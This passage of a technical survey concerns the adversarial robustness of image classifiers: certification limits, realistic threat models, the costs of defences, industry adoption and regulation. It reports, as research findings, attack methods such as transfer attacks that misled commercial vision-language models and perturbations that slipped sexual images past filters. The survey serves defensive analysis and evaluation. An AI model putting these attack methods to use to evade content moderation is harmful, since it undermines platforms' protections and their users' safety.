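To cover the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, Gaussian smoothing has to certify an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. At σ = 1, this would require more than ten billion noisy copies of each image, all classified the same way. At σ = 2, about 6,000 copies would be enough, but p_A, the probability of the correct class under noise, would have to be nearly 99.9%. In Shpilevskiy and colleagues' tests at σ = 2, smoothing with standard diffusion denoising failed on 73% of images to certify that the correct class had a majority.

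Using a different kind of noise doesn't remove the obstacle. Three research groups published related impossibility results for smoothing in 2020. Greg Yang's and Aounon Kumar's groups showed that the largest ℓ∞ radius smoothing can certify shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of colour values. Avrim Blum's group showed that certifying a fixed ℓ∞ radius requires the noise in most colour values to grow in proportion to √d.

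These results leave open how much noise a classifier can tolerate, and it can tolerate more in larger images. Cohen and colleagues point out that averaging neighbouring pixels in an enlarged image cancels part of the noise. Doubling the width and height gives four pixels for every original one, and averaging four independent noise values halves the noise. The defender can then double σ, which doubles the ℓ2 radius. But √d also doubles, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Higher resolution therefore needn't make ℓ∞ certificates worse, but it gives no easy way to improve them.

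Raising σ indefinitely also fails because each class occupies a region of the space of images, and if that region is narrow, strong noise pushes most noisy copies of an image out of it. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses simple regions and finds that as σ grows, the certified radius first rises, then shrinks, and drops to 0 when the smoothed classifier stops predicting the class. For the bounded regions it studies, the largest achievable radius also falls as the number of dimensions grows. In its experiments, the average certified radius stopped rising between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Better denoisers can move that point, but covering 4/255 on ImageNet would require a classifier that is almost never wrong about images with noise twice as strong as the full range from black to white.

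## Do these defences cover the attacks that deployed classifiers face?

In the benchmarks so far, the attacker starts with a given photograph, can change it only slightly and usually knows the model's parameters. People who attack real services face different limits. For example, a photo-sharing site might run every upload through a classifier to find sexual images, block the clear cases and send doubtful ones to human reviewers. A user who wants to post such an image can't see the model's parameters, but can choose the picture and alter it heavily, as long as viewers can still see what it shows.

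| What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Is the change small in norm? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries the service and adjusts the image according to its answers | Repeated access | It can be |
| Builds the change on other models and hopes that it transfers | Public models | Usually |
| Adds a patch to the picture or an object to the scene | Control of part of the image | No |
| Crops, redraws, blurs or recompresses the picture | An image editor | Rarely |

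Changes of the last two kinds usually fall far outside the budgets used in this field. A patch 50 pixels square covers about 5% of a 224×224 image. If it shifts each colour value by half the brightness range, its ℓ∞ size is about 32 times the usual budget of 4/255. Its ℓ2 length is about 43, whereas the certificates in the previous sections mostly have a radius of 0.5 or 1. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can also be a large change, though no viewer would notice it. If the picture has one sharp vertical edge between black and white, the shift has an ℓ2 length of about 26.

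### Do attackers have a reason to keep changes small?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that these defences seldom cover the attacks that deployed classifiers face. They sorted attackers by what the altered input has to preserve and looked for a real example of each kind.

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
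|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given image | None found |
| The content of a given image | Posting a compromising picture of a particular person |
| The look of a genuine input | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Some content of the attacker's choice | Getting any objectionable picture onto a social network |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

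Small-norm research fits the first row best, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a product or service where an attacker would need to meet that condition. Their argument also assumes that attackers prefer the easiest method that works. Papers on defences often mention stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Making the stickers takes expertise, and they may not work on the car's actual system, whereas anyone can knock the sign over. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

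Both assumptions hold for the photo-sharing site. Its attackers belong in the second and fourth rows, and they can use an image editor. They may not even need one. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures and hopes for a mistake. If the classifier misses 5% of prohibited pictures, independently of one another, someone with 50 of them has a 92% chance of getting at least one through. A defence that raises the miss rate to 10% doubles the average number that get through. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so it can make the site easier to attack in this way.

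They also tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ budget. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. When they instead drew a random line across the image, they needed a median of six queries to find an error.

One co-author, Ian Goodfellow, dissented in a separate part of the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easy they are to find, how reliably they recur and whether other models share them. A gradient-based attack does well on all three counts because it can make an undefended model misclassify almost any picture, whereas finding a naturally misclassified picture takes luck.

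The first row may now have an example too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that small perturbations cause production vision-language models (AI systems that answer questions about pictures) to misidentify public figures and to accept sexual images that their filters normally block. A false identification is more convincing if the photograph looks untouched, so an attacker would have a reason to keep the change invisible. The filter example is weaker support because an attacker trying to get an image past a filter would probably accept a visible change.

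### What attackers have been caught doing

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do, whereas Gilmer and colleagues had reasoned from attackers' incentives. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two reports under "evasion" and six under "adversarial machine learning".

They then examined a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left the name out. The researchers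 thought it unlikely that the attackers had calculated gradients to make any of these changes, but said they couldn't be certain without asking them.

Another weakness is that the sample contained only pages the detector was unsure about. A successful gradient-based attack could make the detector confident that a page was harmless, and that page would never have reached the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that crude methods are common and sometimes work, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

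Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook, where one of them worked, filters posts. An attacker has to get past four layers:

1. The first looks for automation, such as scripts that send many requests in a short time.
2. The second looks for fake or compromised accounts.
3. The third looks for unusual behaviour, such as posting much faster than ordinary users do.
4. The fourth examines the content itself, with classifiers for nudity, hate speech and the like.

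Nearly all the research in the preceding sections concerns the fourth layer. A blocked user usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get different responses at different times, so it is hard to learn about the classifier by trial and error. The classifier's weaknesses still matter, because an ordinary user with a genuine account who posts one picture by hand may easily pass the first three layers.

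The main argument against using gradient-based attacks is their cost. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, told researchers in 2022 that the expensive part was building a tool that could produce varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not calculating an adversarial example. AI agents that write software may have since reduced that cost, so observations from 2022 are an unreliable guide to what attackers will do now.

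### Querying the service

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tested image-moderation services from several large companies. Random noise alone fooled the pornography detectors of Microsoft's Azure, Amazon and Google. A more targeted method got 54% of altered images past Azure's detector, the weakest of those tested. Producing such an image could take as few as 50 queries. The companies have had years to replace those detectors, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

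A developer interface that returns a score for every image gives an attacker far more to work with than a social network that silently removes a post. The number of queries is also a poor measure of an attack's cost. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team used only 320 queries, but two experts needed the full 42 days. The third-placed entrant used 608 queries and finished alone in 12 days. Both relied on knowledge of web pages rather than on gradients, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. (A later section covers systems that watch for suspicious runs of queries.)

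### Transfer attacks built from many models

An attacker who expects to be caught querying the target can prepare a transfer attack on their own computer, using other models as sources, and submit the image to the target only once. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how much attacking many source models at once helps. The source models act like training data, because a change that fools dozens of them is less likely to depend on one network's quirks and more likely to exploit something they share with the target.

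They used up to 64 public ImageNet classifiers as sources and attacked seven others, with a budget of 8/255. An attack counted as a success only if the target named the attacker's chosen class. The success rate followed

success rate = α · log T + C

where T is the number of source models and α and C depend on the target and the chosen class. Each doubling of T therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the rate can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255, since at larger sizes the success rate would quickly have reached 100% and hidden the trend.

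They also attacked commercial vision-language models with images crafted to fool 12 public CLIP image encoders. Averaged over five target objects, GPT-4o's description mentioned the attacker's object for 47% of images at 8/255 and 86% at 16/255. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so for 38% and 73%. Companies have since replaced these models, but the attackers needed no access to their parameters.

Liu and colleagues conclude that adding source models can break even adversarial training, but their evidence is thin. Using many source models raised the attack's success rate against two adversarially trained networks by more than 20%. However, one was Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 network, which attacks using repeated small gradient steps had already defeated, and the other used a similarly early method. Neither represents the PGD-trained models at the top of today's rankings.

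White-box robustness also limits transfer attacks. If the 71.0% robust accuracy of AdvXL's ViT-g/14 is close to the true figure, transfer attacks within 4/255 can't push the model's accuracy much below that, however many source models the attacker uses. An undefended classifier has no such lower limit. This is the photo-sharing site's best reason to use adversarial training, because the training would help against a method that requires neither inside knowledge nor repeated queries.

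### Robust models as sources of attacks

Adversarial training may also help the attacker. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. In their main test, they generated attacks on both versions of four small designs and tried them on both versions of eight larger ones. The table gives the larger networks' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

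| Source of the attack | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained models | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary models | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Crafting attacks on robust networks instead of ordinary ones lowered the accuracy of robust targets by 35 points and ordinary targets by 6. The result held across convolutional networks and vision transformers. This is probably because a robust network ignores faint patterns, so an attack on it has to imitate visible features of another class, which other networks also recognise.

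Awad and colleagues see a risk to the whole field, because attackers could use each published robust model against other models. The effect is probably real, but its size under the usual ImageNet limit on pixel changes, 4/255, is unknown. They allowed changes of 16/255, which may be large enough that some attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. They also used "free" adversarial training, one of the faster and weaker variants.

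Attackers can already download the strongest robust ImageNet models, including AdvXL's, and use them to craft attacks. A company that tests its classifier only against attacks crafted on ordinary networks could therefore badly overestimate its safety. In this experiment, robust targets were almost four times as accurate against attacks crafted on ordinary networks as against those crafted on robust ones.

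### Attacks that training did not include

Visible edits are the most likely threat to the photo-sharing site, so it matters whether adversarial training on small changes also helps against other kinds. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of ImageNet attacks that models would not have been trained on, four of them new. The defences of the time gave little protection against these attacks.

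*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports results for five attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks made ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, small spatial distortions, colour shifts and alterations to the image's JPEG compression. A model was scored as correct on an image only if it withstood all five.

| Training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0.5% |
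| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 12.3% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 32.5% |

The last method trains against changes that look small to the human eye, as estimated by a neural network, rather than changes with a small norm. It more than doubled the next best result without using any of the five attacks in training. The test is severe because a model gets no credit for an image unless it withstands all five attacks. Still, the ℓ∞-trained model's score of 0.5% means that at least one attack fooled it on almost every image.

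These are old models, and larger ones may do better. AdvXL's largest model was partly robust to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which it wasn't trained against, but those attacks still make small changes to pixel values rather than distorting or recolouring the image.

There is even less evidence on attacks that use patches and objects. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists working demonstrations, including eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition and stickers that make a stop sign look like a speed limit. These show that such attacks are possible, but not how often they succeed against adversarially trained classifiers. A later section covers certificates designed for patches.

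The site can collect the edited pictures that its reviewers catch and retrain the classifier on them. Benchmarks leave out this advantage, and defences in the research literature usually have to withstand every future attack. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the defender gains a great deal when the attacker has to move first. Retraining works against cropping or a popular filter, which many users repeat, but less well against an attacker who recalculates the change for each new version of the classifier.

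### Is a small-norm certificate worth having?

A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, that this is much less useful than it sounds. They make four main points:

- A service doesn't know the true class of an upload, and an image that someone has already altered can have a certificate for the wrong class.
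- The attacker can choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover, such as a rotation or a change that is small in another norm.
- An attacker who can see the certified radius knows where not to search, which makes finding an adversarial example easier.
- People who hear the word "guaranteed" may neglect other protections.

Mangal and colleagues had defended certification two years earlier. One of them, Matt Fredrikson, later helped develop LipNeXt. They accept that norm bounds don't describe real attackers, but they regard robustness to small changes as a minimum requirement for any classifier used for security. They argue that a proof needs a formal definition, and nobody can write one for "looks the same to a person". If a second neural network judged the similarity, as in perceptual adversarial training, an attacker could fool both networks at once. They add that small-norm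 methods can be extended to some other changes, for example by bounding the angle of a rotation.

They also prove that certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. The proof assumes that the classes are well separated, as Yang and colleagues found in real datasets, and that no change within the budget ε alters an image's true class.

Cullen and colleagues' first objection concerns new uploads, whereas certified accuracy is measured on test images with known labels, so the objection does not contradict this theorem. Mangal and colleagues suggest that a service could check each input for a certificate and either reject inputs without one or pass them to a person. Suppose the photo-sharing site publishes a picture only if its classifier labels it "allowed" with a certified radius of at least ε, and sends the rest to reviewers.

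An attacker starts with a prohibited picture that the classifier recognises and changes it by no more than ε. The altered picture can't get a certificate for "allowed", because the original lies within the certified radius and gets a different answer. So the attack can only send the picture to a reviewer, which is what the site wants. A prohibited picture with a certificate for "allowed" must come from a larger change or from an original that the classifier already got wrong. (With randomized smoothing, this holds except for the small chance of a false certificate.)

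Cullen and colleagues are right, though, that larger changes matter most in practice. A cropped or redrawn picture can be far outside the radius and still get a certificate. The review queue could also be very long. Even at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the smoothing system of Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues left about 29% of ImageNet photographs without a certificate for the right answer. A classifier with only two classes should do better, but reviewers would still have to check every harmless picture without a certificate.

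Mangal and colleagues' "minimum requirement" argument is also less persuasive for this site than for systems in general. Someone who can make any change can make a small one, so a classifier that fails on small changes is insecure. But fixing that weakness does little if the same person can get through just as easily by cropping the image. Mangal and colleagues cite findings that small-norm robustness can improve robustness to other changes, but the ℓ∞-trained model's 0.5% accuracy against the five attacks shows that the benefit can be very small.

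### How common would attacks have to be?

A robust classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures than a standard one, so whether it is worth using depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris calculated a break-even point, assuming that every attack fools the standard model, that attacks have no effect on the robust one and that all errors are equally serious. The robust model is then worth using if its loss of clean accuracy is smaller than the standard model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate. They conclude that most companies should not build robust models.

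Real robust models still fail under some attacks, and a missed attack may cost more than an ordinary mistake. With both changes, the break-even share of attacks is

p = z / (z + kR)

where z is the loss of clean accuracy, R is the robust model's accuracy under attack and k is the cost of a missed attack relative to an ordinary error. AdvXL's largest model has R = 0.71 and is about six points less accurate on clean images than EVA, an ordinary model of similar size. If all errors cost the same, attacks would have to make up about 8% of uploads before the robust model was the better choice. If a missed attack costs 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about one upload in 1,200. A moderation site might plausibly face that many attacks, while a service that sorts holiday photographs probably wouldn't.

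These thresholds are based on results from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the loss of accuracy may be smaller on a two-class task. They also assume that every attack stays within 4/255. If only one attack in ten stays within that limit, and the others fool both models equally often, the threshold would be about one attack in every 120 uploads, even at the higher cost.

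## What would deployment cost, and who has deployed them?

The break-even calculation in the last section included only errors. An operator also has to pay for computation, people to handle images the system can't classify, and repeating the work each time the model changes. These costs differ enormously between defences.

### Computation and delay

Imagine a photo-sharing service that receives 100 million images a day. Its classifier takes 5 milliseconds per image on one accelerator, a chip built for running neural networks. That makes 500,000 seconds of work a day, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so six accelerators could just keep up. (A real service needs spare capacity for busy hours, which raises every figure below in proportion.)

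| Design | Forward passes per image | Accelerators | Undecided images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, same size | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Lipschitz-bounded, same size | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Interval bounds for every image | about 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Smoothing, 100 noisy copies | 100 | 580 | 12 million |
| Smoothing, 1,000 noisy copies | 1,000 | 5,800 | 4 million |
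| Smoothing, 10,000 noisy copies | 10,000 | 58,000 | 1 million |

The last column uses the abstention rates that Cohen and colleagues measured on ImageNet. At an assumed rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour, predictions cost about $100,000 a year for the ordinary service and about $100 million with smoothing over 1,000 copies. A denoiser would add to that cost. The one that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used is almost twice as large as the classifier that follows it. If computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, smoothing with this denoiser would need about 16,000 accelerators instead of 5,800.

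Delay is less of a problem. One accelerator would take 5 seconds to process 1,000 copies in turn, but Cullen and colleagues point out that the copies are independent, so an operator can split them over any number of chips, each with only enough memory for the model. A hundred accelerators would finish in 50 milliseconds, though the total work stays the same. Interval bound propagation needs few passes, but its memory use limits the size of the model. The best networks of that family also need a separate verifier. Verification took 27 seconds per image for Mao and colleagues' small network, and at that rate checking every upload would occupy about 31,000 graphics cards.

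The operator could smooth only some uploads. Smoothing 1% of them with 1,000 copies each would add 58 accelerators, which a large service could afford. The operator would have to choose that 1% by something other than the ordinary classifier's confidence, such as the age of the account, because a successful attack may leave the classifier very confident.

The table's "same size" comparison also understates the cost, because a robust network is less accurate than a standard one of the same size. Huang, Chen and Lin's adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B roughly matches a standard ResNet-50's clean accuracy but has about three and a half times as many parameters. Deploying it would therefore take roughly 20 accelerators instead of six, which is still cheap. Lipschitz-bounded networks cannot currently reach that accuracy by using more parameters, since even the largest LipNeXt is far less accurate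 than a ResNet-50.

Operators have to work out each method's resource requirements themselves. Cullen and colleagues complain that papers on certification rarely compare these requirements. The verification competition VNN-COMP measures running times under common conditions, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks.

### Lost accuracy and undecided images

At 100 million images a day, each percentage point of lost clean accuracy adds a million errors daily, so the six-point gap between AdvXL's largest model and EVA would add 6 million. Many of those would be harmless confusions between similar ImageNet classes.

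For moderation, the mix of errors matters more. Suppose a service receives 100 million uploads a day, one in 1,000 is prohibited, and the robust classifier is one percentage point less accurate on prohibited and harmless pictures alike. Each day, another 1,000 prohibited pictures get through, and the classifier wrongly flags another 999,000 harmless ones. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each flagged picture, the extra work fills about 350 eight-hour shifts a day. An adversarially trained model that adds nothing to the computing budget could therefore still be very expensive. The operator can flag fewer pictures by raising the threshold, but then more prohibited ones get through.

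Abstentions also create reviewing work. With 1,000 noisy copies, the smoothed classifier leaves 4 million pictures a day undecided, which would take about 1,400 shifts to review. Using 10,000 copies instead would save roughly 1,000 of those shifts, but the extra computation would cost $2.5 million a day, or about $2,400 for each shift saved, which is more than it would cost to hire reviewers. The operator could also pass undecided pictures to the ordinary classifier, but an attacker who made the smoothed classifier abstain would then face no defence.

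### Training and updates

Suppose an ordinary training run uses eight accelerators for a week, the service retrains every quarter, and adversarial training triples the computation. The attack steps would then add about 450 accelerator-days a year, compared with the 2,100 the service uses for predictions.

Raff and colleagues estimate a far higher cost, at 100 to more than 1,000 times that of ordinary training. The attack steps alone can't explain such a ratio, but larger models and repeated tuning could account for some of the rest.

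The added cost of robust training matters less when a company classifies more images. If robust training added $1 million to each quarterly update, the large service would pay about a hundredth of a cent for each of its 9 billion images. A company that classifies 10,000 images a day would pay more than a dollar per image. Raff and colleagues' advice that most companies shouldn't build robust models therefore applies much more strongly to small companies than to large ones, for which lost accuracy is the bigger worry.

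Raff and colleagues also recommend regular retraining as a defence, because an attack prepared against the old model may fail on the new one. But each new model needs new robustness tests. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, certifying 500 images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes about 15 hours on one graphics card, which is tolerable for a model retrained once a quarter.

Specialist staff may cost more than the chips. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a data scientist doing defence work said that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive people and millions of dollars a year.

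Before spending any of this, an operator would want to know how often attackers try. Raff and colleagues suggest having people carefully label a random sample of the inputs. If auditors found no attacks among 3,600 uploads, the operator could be 95% confident that attacks made up less than about one upload in 1,200, the threshold calculated earlier for attacks that cost 100 times as much as ordinary errors. But a successful attack that changes the image invisibly looks just like an ordinary mistake. Treating every mistake as a possible attack gives a safe upper limit, but for a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, that limit is too high to be much use.

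### Who uses these defences?

Interviews suggest that few companies had any defence against adversarial examples in the early 2020s. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in fields where security matters, such as banking and healthcare. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems. Only two chose adversarial examples as the attack that would hurt them most, while ten chose poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Three years later, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Only one had implemented any defence, and nearly half had never heard of such attacks.

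The reasons they gave match the budget above fairly well. Deadlines were tight, money was short, and some would not accept lower accuracy. One interviewee said a bank would refuse to accept it because errors cost the bank money. Mink and colleagues also found that no interviewee knew of a ready-made tool, though several said they would look for one in the software libraries and cloud platforms they already used.

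Some of those platforms' customers assume the protection is already there. Ten of the organisations Kumar and colleagues interviewed bought machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts expected the same of popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch. So the decisions of a few large suppliers could matter more than those of hundreds of customers, and interviewing customers wouldn't reveal what the suppliers had decided.

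Practitioners who say in an interview that they use no defences may also be wrong. *Security is not my field* relied on what people knew of their own systems, but in *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), eight of 15 interviews mentioned a measure that works against attacks on machine learning. The practitioners had often built it in without thinking of it as security.

None of this evidence is specific to image classifiers. Only two of Mink and colleagues' 21 participants listed images among their data, and Kumar and colleagues' sample included no makers of cars or drones. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners how many protective measures their organisations had, but the options included documentation and incident response plans, so an organisation could report many measures without having trained a robust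 model.

Low demand is part of the explanation. In the same survey, 17.3% of practitioners said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only three described anything like an adversarial example. Two of those three described self-driving cars misreading images, and both doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

Many systems are also hard for outsiders to reach. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 practitioners about access. Only 4.1% let outsiders both see the model and submit inputs to it, which is what a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs whether or not they could see the model. More than a third allowed no outside queries. Many participants skipped questions, so the true shares could be higher. Nearly half also fine-tuned a model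 made by someone else. If that model is public, an attacker can download it and prepare a transfer attack, so restricted access may protect these systems less than it seems.

The clearest case of a company using robust training comes from malware detection. Researchers got malicious files past Cylance, an antivirus product, by adding text that its detector associated with harmless programs. Raff and colleagues write that robust machine learning was reportedly part of the fix. They see few alternatives in such a case, because home users can take apart the software on their own computers. A classifier inside a phone or a car is exposed in the same way. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model a second line of defence for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since a white-box attacker would first have to break in and steal it.

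There is very little public evidence that production image classifiers use adversarial training or certified defences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists real attacks on image-based systems in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Later, a man used wigs to get fake driving licences accepted. These attacks all involve large changes, which a defence against small-norm perturbations wouldn't cover. The taxonomy has no similar list of deployed defences, and its pages on evasion don't mention any production image classifier that uses adversarial training or certification.

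Deployment in driving, medical imaging and aviation is no better documented. About 9% of the participants in the 2023 access survey worked for car makers or their suppliers and about 15% in healthcare, but its published results cover access to models and data, not defences. In medical imaging there may be little reason to use a robust classifier against deliberate attacks. Raff and colleagues argue that someone who could secretly alter a scan could more easily alter the patient's record. That argument doesn't apply to cars, because anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

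Specialists in certification think adoption is low. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were not widely adopted, and in 2025 Cullen and colleagues described certification research projects as still at a low level of technical readiness. These are informed judgements rather than counts, but they are believable given the costs and the lost accuracy. Adoption of adversarial training is harder to judge, because it leaves no visible trace in the finished product and companies have good reason not to tell attackers about it. Most of the practitioners interviewed did not use it, but we don't know whether the largest image services do.

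### What official texts ask for

NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is not binding, but security teams can use it as a common reference. It names three kinds of defence that have held up against strong attacks: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification (mathematically proving how a network behaves). According to NIST, the first two reduce accuracy, while formal verification needs heavy computation and scales poorly. NIST concludes that building models that resist attack and stay accurate is still an open problem.

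The taxonomy oversimplifies when it calls the conflict between robustness and accuracy inherent, which nobody has shown for photographs. It also says that all three defences add computation during training, but smoothing adds most of its computation at prediction, hence the 5,800 accelerators. The practical advice in a presentation by Vassilev, the taxonomy's lead author, fits the budget better. Vassilev says organisations can't maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness, so they have to set priorities for each system and use.

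The European Union's AI Act goes further by making protection a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

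The article sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't require adversarial training or certificates. A company could argue that human review or monitoring is the appropriate measure for its system. It would also have to consider the article's accuracy requirement, since most of the defences discussed so far lower accuracy.

Many image classifiers fall outside this duty. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification but not ordinary moderation of photographs. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own safety laws. The EU has postponed the duties for covered systems. According to *The National Law Review* (July 2026, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force"), they now apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

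Technical standards are supposed to provide the details. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the parts of the law it covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity for AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope repeats much of Article 15's wording, including the mention of adversarial examples, and adds that the document offers objective criteria for decisions about technical solutions. If those criteria include a test for image classifiers, it could give companies their first concrete target.

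The draft came out on May 15, 2026, and was open for public comment until July 15, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its entry on the website of DIN, the German standards institute. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), have adopted a temporary procedure to speed up AI standards. If the response to a draft is positive, they can publish it without a final vote and leave the comments for the next version. The first edition could therefore come out well before the duties apply, but with known criticisms still unaddressed.

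## Can a defence be added around an existing classifier?

Most of the defences described so far require a new model, but an operator may prefer to keep a classifier that already works. An add-on defence could clean each image before classification, reject suspicious images, monitor incoming requests, or compare the classifier's answers on several masked copies of each image.

### Purification with a diffusion model

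Adversarial purification puts a generative model in front of the classifier to turn each upload into a similar picture without the attacker's change. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It has two steps:

1. Mix the image with Gaussian noise, as diffusion-based smoothing does. The share of noise depends on a chosen time t* between 0 and 1.
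2. Run a pretrained diffusion model backwards from t* to 0 in many small steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh randomness. Then pass the result to the classifier.

Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as more noise is added. But noise also hides the content of the picture, so the noise level t* has to be large enough to mask the attack and small enough to keep the object recognisable. The theorem guarantees nothing about any single image, whereas denoised smoothing can certify individual images.

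On 512 ImageNet images, DiffPure with an ordinary ResNet-50 had 67.79% clean accuracy and 40.93% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 37.89% robust accuracy on the same images. Because DiffPure doesn't train on any particular attack, it seemed to protect against changes that adversarial training misses. On CIFAR-10, it kept 55.0% accuracy under small spatial distortions, compared with 4.8% for a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Nie and colleagues concede that it can't handle colour changes, because diffusion models are sensitive to them.

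The other drawback is speed. Classifying one ImageNet picture took 17.14 seconds with DiffPure and 0.062 seconds without it. With DiffPure, the photo-sharing service in the last section, which gets 100 million uploads a day, would need about 20,000 graphics cards.

### How purification fares under stronger attacks

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient of the whole system, including all the denoising steps. Storing every step takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The accuracy of that gradient depends on the numerical solver.

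Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead attacked a shortened purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so that they could calculate the gradient directly. They averaged the gradient over 20 random runs. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD fell from 74.38% with the adjoint method to 46.84% with theirs. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. AutoAttack, the usual standard, only reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 63.60%, so it badly overestimates the robustness of this kind of defence. *ADBM* (2024) later retested DiffPure with full gradients and reported 45.83%.

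The drop on ImageNet looks much smaller. Lee and Kim measured 38.71% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50, just below the 39.11% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. But they ran only 20 attack steps on ImageNet, versus 200 on CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet figure is probably too high. Thorough tests are slow. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier processed 16 images a day on an A100 graphics card, a rate at which 512 images would take 32 days.

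Real protection is also hard to distinguish from gradient masking. When Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. Random steps may remove the attacker's change, but they also make the gradient noisy, and Nie and colleagues used an attack that Lee and Kim later improved on.

Adding a purifier to a robust classifier can make it less robust. The robust accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 69.03% to 58.24% behind a purifier with light noise, and to 52.97% with heavier noise. Nie and colleagues, using a weaker attack, had found that adding a purifier improved robustness.

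### Newer purifiers

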